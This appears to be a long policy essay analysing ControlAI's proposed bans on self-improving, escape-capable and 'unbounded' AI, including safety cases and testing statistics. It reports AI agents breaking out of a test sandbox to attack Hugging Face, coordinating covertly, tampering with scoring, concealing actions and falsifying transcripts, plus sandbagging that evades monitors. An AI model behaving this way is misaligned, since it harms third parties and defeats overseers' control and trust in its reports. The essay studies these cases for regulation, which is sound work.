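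The critic's word "controversial" is accurate. Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* cites a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers in which 53% thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely. The survey defined this as a feedback loop in which AI automates most research and development, making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Researchers are divided over ControlAI's fear, but legislators do not need a consensus to act on a risk that about half of those surveyed considered at least as likely as not.

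The legal scholar Peter Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, doubts the explosion for a different reason. He argues that people have cause to fear systems more capable than themselves, and that an AI able to improve itself would have the same cause to fear the improved version. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most accounts assume and that regulators should put more effort into other risks. But his argument concerns what an AI would choose to do, and Anthropic and OpenAI assign research to their models, so the feedback could begin without any model choosing it. The fear Salib describes would hinder this only if it led models to refuse the work or deliberately do it badly.

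### Safeguards short of a ban

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) would allow AI-led research under four safeguards, which apply once AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. "Significantly" is no more exact than "major", and the paper acknowledges that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. But a mistake about the threshold would have milder consequences than under a ban, because a developer who crossed it would have extra duties instead of an illegal project.

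One safeguard is a set of tools to detect AI agents inside the company that seriously misuse its computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run or researching weapons of mass destruction. This would help against an agent that acts on its own, but not against a developer who deliberately uses AI to get more out of a capped training run, which is what ControlAI's second aim concerns.

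Another safeguard is that developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train, test and ensure the safety of their systems, even as AI takes over these processes. If Claude led so much of the work that Anthropic's staff could no longer explain how the next model was made, the company would have to slow down until they could. Research could then go no faster than people could understand it, which comes close to the plan's own goal of keeping feedback slow and supervisable. But a company in a race may be reluctant to admit that its staff no longer understand the work, so someone outside the company would have to check.

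Under other proposals, governments would wait for signs of danger. Noahpinion suggests that they specify in advance the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a company passed that point, incentives would steer its resources from the riskiest research towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP, a US think tank, wants Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, and the centre to write guidelines for managing the risks of rapid improvement. A threshold based on the observed pace of progress could be reached too late because, as the formula shows, most of the acceleration arrives when AI already does most of the work. A threshold based on the share of research that companies delegate to AI would give earlier warning.

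ControlAI's rule needs no such warning because it applies from the start, but it is stricter than the plan's general approach, which lets a developer proceed with a convincing safety justification. The 2025 brief has no exception for a company that can show an outside inspector that its researchers still understand and check everything its models contribute. Such an exception would fit the aim of keeping the feedback supervisable, and it would give companies a reason to preserve that understanding as they delegate more. It would not protect the other limits, since a well-supervised model can still find a way to get five times as much from the same computation.

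## The ban on systems that can leave their environment

A Narrow Path would ban AIs "capable of breaking out of their environment". The wording is from a list of the plan's conditions by starship006 (2024), the critic who objected to the ban on self-improvement but found this one reasonable. An AI's environment is the computers, files and network connections its operator has given it. Developers usually enforce the boundary with a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer where a program can run without touching anything outside.

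ControlAI's 2025 brief goes further than requiring that AI systems be unable to escape. It would also let the regulator forbid them to connect to anything outside their environment, "even with authorisation", if the regulator judges the extent of that access unsafe by design. A company could therefore break the rule with a connection it set up on purpose. The brief gives no test for what is unsafe by design.

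A British government exercise shows why ControlAI might want this clause. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set AI agents hacking challenges on simulated networks and left internet access on, since a human attacker would have it. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions over 122 runs but no real-world harm, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. No agent left the sandbox, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The 2024 wording would therefore not cover the case, but the 2025 wording could.

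It is harder to tell whether the ban would cover Anthropic's accidents. Three of its models got into three organisations' systems during tests that should have been offline. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, human error or a misunderstanding between the laboratories and a testing contractor had left the internet connection open in most of the recent incidents of this kind. The models went beyond the environment Anthropic intended for them, but they didn't have to break through any barrier to do so.

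### Ability, attempt and success

Both versions of the rule forbid an ability. But the brief calls the things it prohibits "behaviours", and ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan would have companies show that an AI "will not use" forbidden capabilities, which implies that it may have them. A legislator would have to decide whether to ban the ability to break out, attempts to break out, or only successful breakouts, because each requires different evidence.

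Testers can prove that a model is able to leave a sandbox by watching it do so, but proving that it lacks the ability is much harder. A model that stayed inside may have had no reason to leave, been given poor tools, or done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Gideon Daniel Giftson T raised this problem in a review of the plan, according to a reviewer's comment preserved by Longterm Wiki. The result also depends on the sandbox, since the same model may escape from a badly configured one but not from a good one. The phrase "capable of breaking out of their environment" therefore describes a model and an environment together, so testing the model alone can't show whether the phrase applies.

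To prove an attempt, an investigator needs records of what the system did and has to interpret them. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent never ran the scripts and that OpenAI was unsure why it had written them. A law against attempts would have to specify whether writing such scripts counts as an attempt.

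Testers can use simulations to measure how often a model attempts something forbidden. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Even a very low rate of breakout attempts would be worrying when a company runs many agents. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting a breakout, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 70%. Testers would need about 3,000 runs without a single attempt to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000, and the result would apply only to conditions like those of the test.

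A successful breakout is the easiest of the three to prove, because the victim has records too, but by then the harm may have happened. Existing law does not cover such breakouts well. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* explains that a basic offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires a person who intends to gain unauthorised access, and Alston & Bird (2026) describe a similar difficulty with the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. ControlAI's rule would hold the developer responsible without proof that any person intended the break-in.

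### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit software flaws and had lowered their usual safeguards for the test. An internal model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release was mostly responsible, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

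The agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and said publicly two days later that its models were responsible.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated independently and published their findings in August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* put the number of agents at about 1,200, of which about 700 joined the attack. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, the agents were supposed to work alone but found a way to communicate, divided up the labour and shared discoveries. Some of their tasks were practically impossible as set,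 and some agents tried to interfere with the scoring or conceal what they had done.

METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked, though press accounts often describe them as looking for the answers to their test.

OpenAI called the models' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tasks. In its report, OpenAI blamed a combination of more capable agents, weak containment and incentives that favoured finishing a task over respecting boundaries, according to a summary in Marks & Clerk's *OpenAI releases detailed report into Hugging Face hack*. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the testing organisation Palisade Research, was harsher in Khaleej Times' *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026), saying the models understood that OpenAI didn't want them to break out and hack another company, "but they did it anyway". The evidence of concealment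 gives his view some support. But a regulator could enforce ControlAI's rule without settling this question, because the rule does not depend on what the model understood.

After the attack, OpenAI said it had strengthened the safeguards around its tests, Khaleej Times reported. In August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its AIs, as Bilge and Miotti noted in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026), an article for ControlAI. "Critical" is the most dangerous rating in OpenAI's safety framework.

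About two months after the attack became known, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to The Indian Express. The company also announced a new system for disclosing such incidents and warned that development could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer". By then Altman and the heads of Anthropic and xAI were calling for a slowdown.

OpenAI has published a framework that suggests it would share information voluntarily. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that competition could lead a company to reconsider how open to be.

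### When the rule would have applied

Before OpenAI trained the internal model, nobody could have shown that it would be able to break out, but a regulator could reasonably have presumed so from incidents involving similar models. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model emailed one of the company's safety leads to say that it was browsing the internet, although its test had begun with no connection. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The May incident came to light only later, so a regulator would have known about it in time only if there had been a duty to report such incidents.

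The rule could have helped most just before the test. ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan would require companies to make their case "before they run" a system, including for an internal test. A law that applied only at public release would not have covered a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Like the ban on self-improvement, the rule would apply to models of any size.

Since OpenAI was testing the models' skill at hacking, it could hardly have argued that they lacked the skill to break out, and would have had to argue that the sandbox would hold. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) requires such an argument to establish that the system can affect the world only through a small number of intended channels, and that it can't cause unacceptable harm through them. In July the first claim would have been false. The rule would have prevented the break-in only if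 an inspector had found the weakness that OpenAI missed, or had insisted on a test with no internet connection at all. Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested the second measure after the attack.

A developer has to run a model to learn what it can do, but would need permission to run it. Testers can get round this by placing one sandbox inside another. The inner one is just strong enough that leaving it would reveal a worrying skill, and the outer one is as strong as they can make it. Miotti gave the Future of Life Institute an example that happened to work like this. When OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking challenge that was broken, o1 gained control of the virtual machine around the challenge and started a new environment in which it could solve the challenge. It crossed one boundary but never left the server. Miotti acknowledged that people dispute whether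 this counts as breaking out, and wanted outside inspectors to decide such cases under clear rules. As a further reason for using outsiders, Bilge and Miotti cite a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models were too dangerous.

A ban on attempts could have applied during the test. The incident was already under way on 9 July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, and OpenAI did not notice it until ten days later. Closer monitoring might have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. But some agents falsified their own transcripts, so the monitors would also have needed records that the agents could not alter.

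A ban only on successful escapes would have applied on 11 July at the earliest, and in practice only once OpenAI had identified its own agents. The brief would then have allowed the regulator to delete the systems involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using.

### Whether the rule bans every coding agent

The obvious objection to ControlAI's rule is that it bans every capable coding agent, whether or not the agent has ever tried to leave its sandbox. A good coding agent has to read unfamiliar software, find its faults, run commands and try something else when a command fails, and these are most of the skills it needs to get out.

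For the leading models, this objection is largely right. According to Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, the laboratories can no longer guarantee with their current systems that agents will not escape. The problem extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. In March, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that a model had connected to an outside server without authorisation and was trying to mine cryptocurrency. But the objection goes too far if it includes every tool that writes code. A small model that completes a line as a programmer types cannot run commands, and nothing suggests that it could escape.

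Miotti partly answered this when he told the Future of Life Institute that the company should bear the burden of proof and should not deliberately develop models that can break out. If it finds that a model has this ability, he said, it has to remove or constrain it, and if it can do neither, the system "shouldn't be around". He also said developers should build the environment so that a breakout is impossible. On this account, a skilled coding agent could stay legal if its environment contained it securely.

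ControlAI could add two replies that Miotti did not make in the interview. It could point out that the plan refers to "their environment", so an agent that can escape a poor sandbox still complies if it runs only in one it cannot escape. Or it could accept that the rule bans the most capable coding agents for now, and argue that a plan to hold back dangerous AI for 20 years should ban them until containment improves.

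The reply about the environment works well for a laboratory test, where one company controls everything, but less well for a product. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* notes that AI companies now make every effort to connect their models to the internet, and customers want agents that can install software and use their accounts. Each customer sets up a different environment, and the developer cannot inspect them all. Clymer and colleagues also rated arguments from isolation as strong today but weak in scalability, meaning they become less convincing as models become more capable. The developer would have to restrict the agent to environments the developer had tested, and test them again for each new model. The regulator would still have to decide how much access to outside systems to allow.

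## What "bounded" means: the ban on systems without a safety justification

In A Narrow Path, an AI system is bounded if its developer can give a sound argument, in advance, that it will not use certain dangerous abilities. ControlAI calls these abilities "capabilities of concern" and calls the argument, together with its evidence, a "safety justification". If nobody can give one, the system is unbounded, and the plan would ban it.

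Miotti admitted to the Future of Life Institute that the name is "a little bit arcane", and explained it by comparison with other kinds of engineering. Before building a bridge, engineers calculate how many cars it can carry. The designers of a nuclear power plant work out from the blueprint how the plant could fail, how much pressure it can withstand and how large its safety margins are. AI developers build large models without any such calculation. Miotti said that bridges built this way wouldn't stand and power plants would explode all the time.

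### How the rule would work

The regulator first names a capability of concern. Miotti would include any ability that is dangerous or that a country's law forbids, such as helping to develop biological weapons or giving out classified information about nuclear weapons. The developer then argues for a claim about the system, for example that this model, with these tools, will not help anyone make a biological weapon. The regulator judges the argument and refuses permission if the developer has none, even if nobody has evidence that the system is dangerous.

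Whether a system is "unbounded" therefore depends on what people know about it as well as on the system itself. A model with unchanged parameters could be unbounded in March and bounded in September because researchers had found a way to interpret them. It would become unbounded again if someone found a mistake in the justification for its safety. Some harmless systems would be illegal because nobody could explain why they were harmless.

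In its 2025 brief, ControlAI calls the argument a safety case, a term already in use in aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that argues step by step, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where it will operate. Under that definition, a regulator can accept a small risk and can approve a system for one use only. ControlAI's brief requires "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern", but doesn't mention a tolerable level of risk or a particular use.

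Miotti was less strict in the interview. He spoke of what a developer could expect under given conditions, and thought a very confident estimate would be enough, since complete certainty is always hard to reach. He didn't put a number on "very confident", which matters because the developer needs an argument for every capability on the list. If the list had 20 entries and each argument had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 64%.

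The rule also covers less than its name suggests. AI developers would have to rule out only the abilities on the regulator's list, not dangerous ones that nobody had thought of. A bridge's weight limit, by contrast, applies to any mixture of vehicles, including models that no one has designed yet. One of Miotti's reasons for the rule was that developers don't know everything their systems can do, which is mostly a worry about unlisted abilities. A regulator could cover more of these with broad entries, such as running programs on a computer, but then many useful systems would fail to meet the rule.

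### Cannot or will not

ControlAI has not been consistent about what the developer has to show. Miotti first wanted developers to be able to say that a system "will be able to do this, but not that". In his next answer he said he would accept a demonstration that a general system "will not" give out dangerous information, and the 2025 brief has the wording "won't use". Proof that a system lacks an ability would meet either standard, but proof that it won't use the ability would not meet the first, because the system could still have it.

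Clymer and colleagues distinguish these claims as arguments from inability (the system couldn't cause a catastrophe), control (other measures would stop it) and trustworthiness (it could cause one but won't). They add a fourth argument for much more powerful AI, which relies on the judgement of credible AI advisors.

The difference would determine whether most chatbots are legal. Suppose a model could explain how to make a nerve agent but always refuses to. If the developer has to show that the model is unable to explain it, the model is illegal, and the developer could make it legal only by removing so much of its chemistry knowledge that students could hardly use it for their coursework. If the developer only has to show that the model will not explain it, the model could stay legal. This second standard would allow many more useful systems, but it is very hard to meet for a capable model,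 because the developer's argument would have to cover every way a user might phrase the request, including tricks for getting round refusals.

ControlAI probably intends "will not", since both the brief and the Direct Institutional Plan use that wording and Miotti said that he didn't want to prescribe how developers should meet the requirement. The brief is stricter about breakout, where systems "must not be able to escape". A model that could leave its sandbox but reliably stayed inside would therefore satisfy the rule on unbounded systems but break the rule on breakout. The stricter wording is arguably justified, because the ban on breakout also protects the plan's other measures.

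### When the argument is due

The texts also set different deadlines for showing that a system is safe. A Narrow Path would let developers deploy a system only with a safety justification, but under the brief nobody should develop an unbounded system either. The Direct Institutional Plan would have companies justify a system's safety before running it. In one answer, Miotti praised engineers for knowing a machine's limits before they develop it, and then wanted AI developers to know their systems' limits before deployment.

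If a developer must justify a system's safety before development, there is no model to examine yet. The developer can cite only the design, the training data, the planned amount of computation and the kinds of output the system will be able to produce. That may be enough for a system with one narrow task, but it seldom will be for a general model, because scaling laws don't predict particular abilities.

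With a deadline before the first run, the developer would have the model's parameters to draw on but no test results, since a test is itself a run. Read strictly, this deadline may be no later than the one before development, because a network makes predictions at every step of its training, and developers also train agents by having them carry out tasks with real software. A law would need to specify whether these runs count. If they don't, the developer could first argue that the test environment will contain the model whatever it can do, then use the test results in an argument about the model itself.

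With a deadline before deployment, the developer would have all the test results, but the tests themselves would be unregulated, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. The Centre for Future Generations wants policymakers to consider rules for the stage before development, partly because some dangerous abilities may appear only once a system is in use. That is a good reason to start early, but also a reason to doubt that a developer will know enough at any of the three deadlines.

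ControlAI may want a safety argument at each stage, because the brief says licences should ensure that models are safe "before, during, and after development". The brief doesn't explain how much developers would have to show at each stage. If they had to show before training that a model could not do any of the listed things, almost all of today's general models would be illegal. Some might be allowed if developers instead had to show, before deployment, that the model would not do them.

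Miotti's own examples fit different deadlines. He would accept a guarantee that a general model had never seen any chemical data and had not worked out chemistry from the rest of its training text. A developer could prepare much of that argument before training by filtering the data, but could not be sure until later whether the model had worked out any chemistry for itself. He would also accept proof from interpretability, the study of what a network's parameters do, which requires a finished network.

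### Three systems and one forbidden ability

The capabilities that the 2025 brief would prohibit include unauthorised replication, in which a system copies itself to another computer without permission. To do this, the system would have to obtain its own program and parameters, reach another machine, copy the files there and start them.

A chess engine receives a position and returns a move. Many engines now contain a neural network whose parameters nobody can interpret, but the developer doesn't need to interpret them to show that the engine can't copy files. A move consists of a starting square, a destination and occasionally the piece that a pawn turns into, so the engine has only a few thousand possible outputs, and none of them copies a file. The rest of the engine is ordinary code, which an inspector can read to check that it doesn't send files anywhere. The developer could make this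 argument before training the network. An engine can play far better than any human and still be bounded, because the limit comes from what it can output.

In the Future of Life Institute's (2023) scheme of risk levels, a system that only plays chess is an example of the lowest level, and its developer has no duties before training or deployment. ControlAI's brief would apply its prohibitions to systems of every size, so on a literal reading, a student who writes a chess program would need a safety case. A one-paragraph safety case would be enough, but a sensible regulator would approve the whole category instead of reviewing each program separately.

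AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of building blocks. It has far more possible outputs than a chess engine, but they are all descriptions of shapes, and a description of a shape can't start a program on another computer. Miotti makes much the same argument, on the condition that nobody connects AlphaFold to tools that could do more. If a company built it into an agent that studied the shapes and ordered laboratory experiments, it would need a new argument for the combined system.

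AlphaFold passes this test easily only because the capability of concern is replication. If the regulator asked about biological weapons, the form of the output would prove little, since a protein's shape might help somebody modify a toxin. Miotti described AlphaFold as bounded to the domain of protein folding. That is enough to rule out dangers outside the domain, such as replication, but some of the danger from biological weapons may lie inside it. The developer would have to argue that the predictions add very little to what a weapon-maker could do without them, which requires knowledge of weapons as well as of AlphaFold.

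The third system is a general language model that works as an agent. The model writes text, and a program carries out any commands in that text on a computer. The model can output any command, so the developer can't reuse the argument for the chess engine. The developer can't rely on the training data either, because it contains instructions for copying files, renting servers and installing software. These are also ordinary office tasks that customers pay for, so the developer can hardly claim that the agent is bad at them.

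The developer could argue that the agent can't reach its own parameters. When customers use an agent over the internet, the parameters usually stay on the company's servers while the commands run somewhere else. This argument is reasonable, but the agent might still use a stolen password to start more copies of itself through the same service, and the brief doesn't specify whether that counts as replication. The argument may also fail for agents that do research inside the company, if their computers have access to the parameters.

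Otherwise the developer has to argue that the agent won't try, whatever its task and whoever gives the instructions. As far as Miotti knew in 2024, nobody had bounded a general system. He disagreed with Docker's suggestion that "unbounded" might simply mean "general", as opposed to narrow systems such as AlphaFold. He thinks general systems can be bounded in principle with better interpretability or new methods of design and training, though perhaps not full superintelligence. In his view, the agent is banned because it lacks a safety argument, and it would become legal if someone supplied one.

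### Bounded AI as an alternative to general AI

ControlAI makes boundedness a condition for permitting a system. Mateusz uses it to describe a product that companies might build instead of AGI in *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post he wrote in early 2025 at the research organisation Convergence Analysis. He supposes that a pause looks unlikely and that nobody will learn in time how to make arbitrarily powerful AI safe. In that case, he proposes, people could build systems powerful enough to be worth having but too limited to cause a catastrophe.

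His Bounded AI can have large effects, but only within a chosen domain, and even there it obeys constraints that prevent serious damage. An AI is unbounded if nobody can justify an upper limit on its capabilities that would rule out catastrophe. This definition closes the gap in ControlAI's rule because the limit must rule out catastrophe from any source, not just the listed ones. It also gives the regulator a much vaguer standard to apply.

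Mateusz pictures each capability as a separate dimension and looks for a "Goldilocks Zone", where a system is capable enough to deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence but lacks the combinations of capabilities that make it dangerous. Considering combinations is useful because a regulator who checks capabilities one at a time could miss dangers that arise when a system has several together. For example, skill at drug research may be acceptable only in a system that can't manipulate people or copy itself.

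He also judges the model together with its surroundings, because the whole arrangement affects the world. The same model becomes more capable when someone gives it tools, and less capable when a monitor watches its reasoning and intervenes. ControlAI needs to clarify that its rule also applies to the whole arrangement. Otherwise, a company could justify the safety of a model alone and then sell it as part of an agent.

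Mateusz argues that people who are unsure of a system's limits should make sure they can interrupt it. This works only if they can notice harmful effects before those effects become unacceptable, and if the system isn't clever enough to get around the controls. OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that the first condition is a big assumption.

The post's examples show how hard the limits are to draw. For an AI software engineer, the required capability is software engineering, and one of the forbidden capabilities is deliberately introducing backdoors (hidden ways into a program). But an engineer who can recognise and remove a backdoor knows most of what is needed to write one. An assistant that manages a user's computer needs general computer skills, but must lack the skill to get around its safety measures. In both cases the forbidden ability is largely the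 required one put to a different use, so in practice a developer would have to argue that the system will not misuse its skills.

For an assistant that searches for new drugs, the post would forbid skill at persuasion and the computer skills needed to copy itself. It wouldn't forbid the ability to design poisons, which is close to the ability to design medicines. The main protection there is that a person or a conventional program checks every experiment before the assistant carries it out. The post uses the term "high-risk domains" for fields like this one, where useful capabilities are hard to separate from harmful ones, and acknowledges that such fields are common. It also accepts that people can bound a system only in a domain they understand well. For now, that rules out automating AI safety research as a whole, though perhaps not some of its parts.

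As evidence that an AI system can have some capabilities without others, Mateusz mentions that OpenAI's o1 answered doctoral-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. Nobody designed such weaknesses, and they can shrink as quickly as the leading models' weakness at the ARC-AGI-3 games did in 2026. A developer can't base a safety justification on a weakness that the next model may not have. AlphaFold is a better example because its designers chose its limits. Mateusz cites it as a system that already delivers important benefits and won't cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

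A commenter under the post doubted that bounded systems would keep people from building unbounded ones. The commenter wrote that a world that reasonable wouldn't be rushing ahead with so little understanding, and that persuading the leading companies wouldn't be enough because many others would soon be able to build powerful AI. The reply was that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI are in use, though changing it won't be easy. The objection is weaker against A Narrow Path, which would make unbounded systems illegal and so requires ControlAI to persuade governments rather than rely on companies to prefer bounded systems.

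The same discussion contains a more serious problem for both proposals. At the current level of understanding, it seems hard to build the ideal AI, which would reason very well about a narrow domain but be unable to reason about general matters such as how to take over the world. AlphaFold shows that this is possible for a task with a fixed kind of input and output, but running a drug research programme involves reading widely, making plans and dealing with surprises. Mateusz leaves open how large the Goldilocks Zone is and whether it exists.

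### Bounded parts in a larger system

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) proposes getting general ability from many limited agents. It defines a bounded agent as one whose information, architecture, resources or affordances (the actions open to it) limit how well it can pursue its objective. The paper argues that AI developers, who usually treat such limits as obstacles, can also choose them deliberately. A bounded multi-agent system connects these agents through explicit interfaces and divides the work among them.

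A developer could use this approach to split the agent that failed the replication test into several agents. One could read websites but not run programs, another could run programs on a computer with no network connection, and a third could pass the results to a person. None of them could take all the steps replication requires.

By itself, though, the definition excludes almost nothing, because every real agent has limited memory and computing power. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face are bounded in this sense. Hyland and colleagues describe a way to build systems, while ControlAI requires an argument about what a system will do. The building method could support that argument if the interfaces were simple enough for an inspector to check, as the chess engine's moves are.

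The safety argument would have to cover the agents as a group, and it would fail if they found another way to communicate, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did in July 2026. Even a working interface offers little protection if it carries ordinary text, because an agent with no network connection could ask another agent to send something for it. Restricting the messages agents can exchange makes the safety argument easier, but it also makes it harder for them to do the complicated work that made a general agent attractive.

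## What evidence could support a safety justification

In its 2025 brief, ControlAI asks developers for "robust arguments" but doesn't explain what would make an argument robust or how to settle a disagreement between a company's experts and the regulator's.

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the developer of a cancer-detection network, for example, could point out that it has seen only medical images, can output only text and has no access to anything that runs code. He thought this was enough to be confident that the network won't hack other systems. For a general model, he would accept proof from interpretability or a guarantee that it has learned no chemistry, and he left it to companies to find other ways to justify its safety.

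This flexibility is reasonable, since a list of approved tests would soon be out of date. But without any standard of proof, the rule would allow a strict regulator to reject every application and a lenient one to approve nearly all of them.

The usual definitions of a safety case don't fill this gap. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which the World Economic Forum (2025) quotes in a discussion of red lines for AI, requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the phrase "acceptably safe", which is no more exact than Buhl and colleagues' "safe enough". Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants can base that decision partly on long records of how components fail, but no such record exists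 for a newly trained AI model.

### Limits that an inspector can check

A system's limits can come from the design around the model or from the model itself. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls the first kind "control-based". For example, the design may block internet access or allow only approved tools. The paper calls a limit "intrinsic" if the developer assumes that the model cannot take a harmful action or would refuse to.

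Control-based limits usually have the best evidence. An inspector can read the list of permitted tools and check the network settings, and the result holds regardless of what the model has learned. The chess engine and AlphaFold passed the replication test this way. The evidence fails if the software that enforces the limit has a flaw, as OpenAI's sandbox did in July 2026, or if a customer later connects the system to something new.

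Developers can also narrow the model itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests training an agent on a limited dataset for one task, or distilling it from a general model by training a smaller network to copy the larger one's answers. The developer can then restrict the agent's actions to its field, such as driving a car. The paper warns that some risk remains and that narrow AIs could collude, but suggests people might operate them safely if the risk of losing control is small enough. Such an agent could meet Miotti's standard of a very confident estimate, though not a standard of certainty.

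The developer of a narrow system doesn't have to predict its individual answers. Keep the Future Human points out that everyone can predict that a top chess program will only play chess, even though nobody can foresee its moves.

Miotti's guarantee about chemistry would require only one narrow gap in a general model's knowledge, but even that would be hard to ensure. If 1% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens concerns chemistry, and a filter removes 99.9% of that, about 100 million tokens remain, as much text as a few hundred textbooks. The guarantee would also no longer hold once someone gave the model a web browser.

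### Tests that a model cannot do something

For a capable general model, the developer needs evidence of what the model itself can do. Clymer and colleagues describe how testers can get some of this evidence without having the model attempt a catastrophe. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, first lists strategies that users or the model could use to cause the harm. It then designs "proxy tasks", chosen so that a model unable to do them would also be unable to carry out those strategies. For unauthorised replication, a proxy task might be to set up a large, harmless program on an unfamiliar server, because a model that can't do this can't set up a copy of itself either.

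Success at a proxy task doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because replication has other difficult steps. Failure is stronger evidence, but only if the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the model will be. The model must also remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use. People may write better software around it even if its parameters stay fixed, so a justification based on such tests should list the tools it assumes and have an expiry date.

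The testers must also draw out everything the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games show how much difference elicitation can make. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' safety policies include evaluations meant to elicit a model's full capabilities, typically during training, before deployment and afterwards.

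No team of testers can try as many things as the public will. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi concluded that testers must assume others will get more out of a model than they did, and that companies should set their danger thresholds low enough to allow for this. This is sensible, but nobody knows how large the margin should be. The gap between Astra's two scores was 37 percentage points, and no theory predicts the gap for the next model or for a biology test.

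A model's refusal during a test is not evidence that it lacks a capability. The International Center for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* notes that current safety methods often suppress dangerous capabilities without removing them, so they can still be exploited. A developer who wants to claim that a model lacks a capability therefore has to test a version that does not refuse.

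A model might also do badly on tests on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform strategically without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI created these conditions deliberately, so the result doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being pushed. But it does mean that reading a model's reasoning after a failed test is a less reliable way to check whether it tried to pass.

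Developers of the leading models can no longer argue that their models are incapable of certain kinds of harm. OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", meaning that with suitable tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore could not tell a regulator that Astra is unable to attack other computers, and would have to argue that Astra won't attack them or that something else will prevent it from doing so.

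### What 10,000 clean tests prove

An argument that a model won't do something depends on a failure rate, because nobody can test every possible request. Suppose that a model fails on any given use with probability *p*, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance that it passes *n* tests without a failure is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

To find the highest failure rate that such a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance equal to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so

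*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A popular model may handle a billion requests, and at that rate it would fail 300,000 times. The true rate may be zero, but the tests can't rule out that many failures. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, testers would need three billion tests without a failure.

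How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. Society could tolerate 300,000 rude replies. If each failure is useful advice on making a pathogen, most recipients will have no wish to make one, but if even one in 100,000 does, the advice will reach someone who wants to make a pathogen in three cases. A regulator would therefore have to set a different tolerable failure rate for each capability of concern, and ordinary testing could never show that a model meets the rate set for the most dangerous ones.

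The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, and they often aren't. If the testers produced their 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 requests, and the model responds the same way to every version of a request, they have in effect run only 100 tests. The bound is then 3%, a hundred times higher.

The bound holds only for uses that resemble the tests. Suppose one real use in a thousand is of a kind the testers never tried. The clean record contains no information about those uses, and in the worst case the model fails at all of them, which adds a million failures to the 300,000. The testers can't measure this share in advance because they don't know what they have left out.

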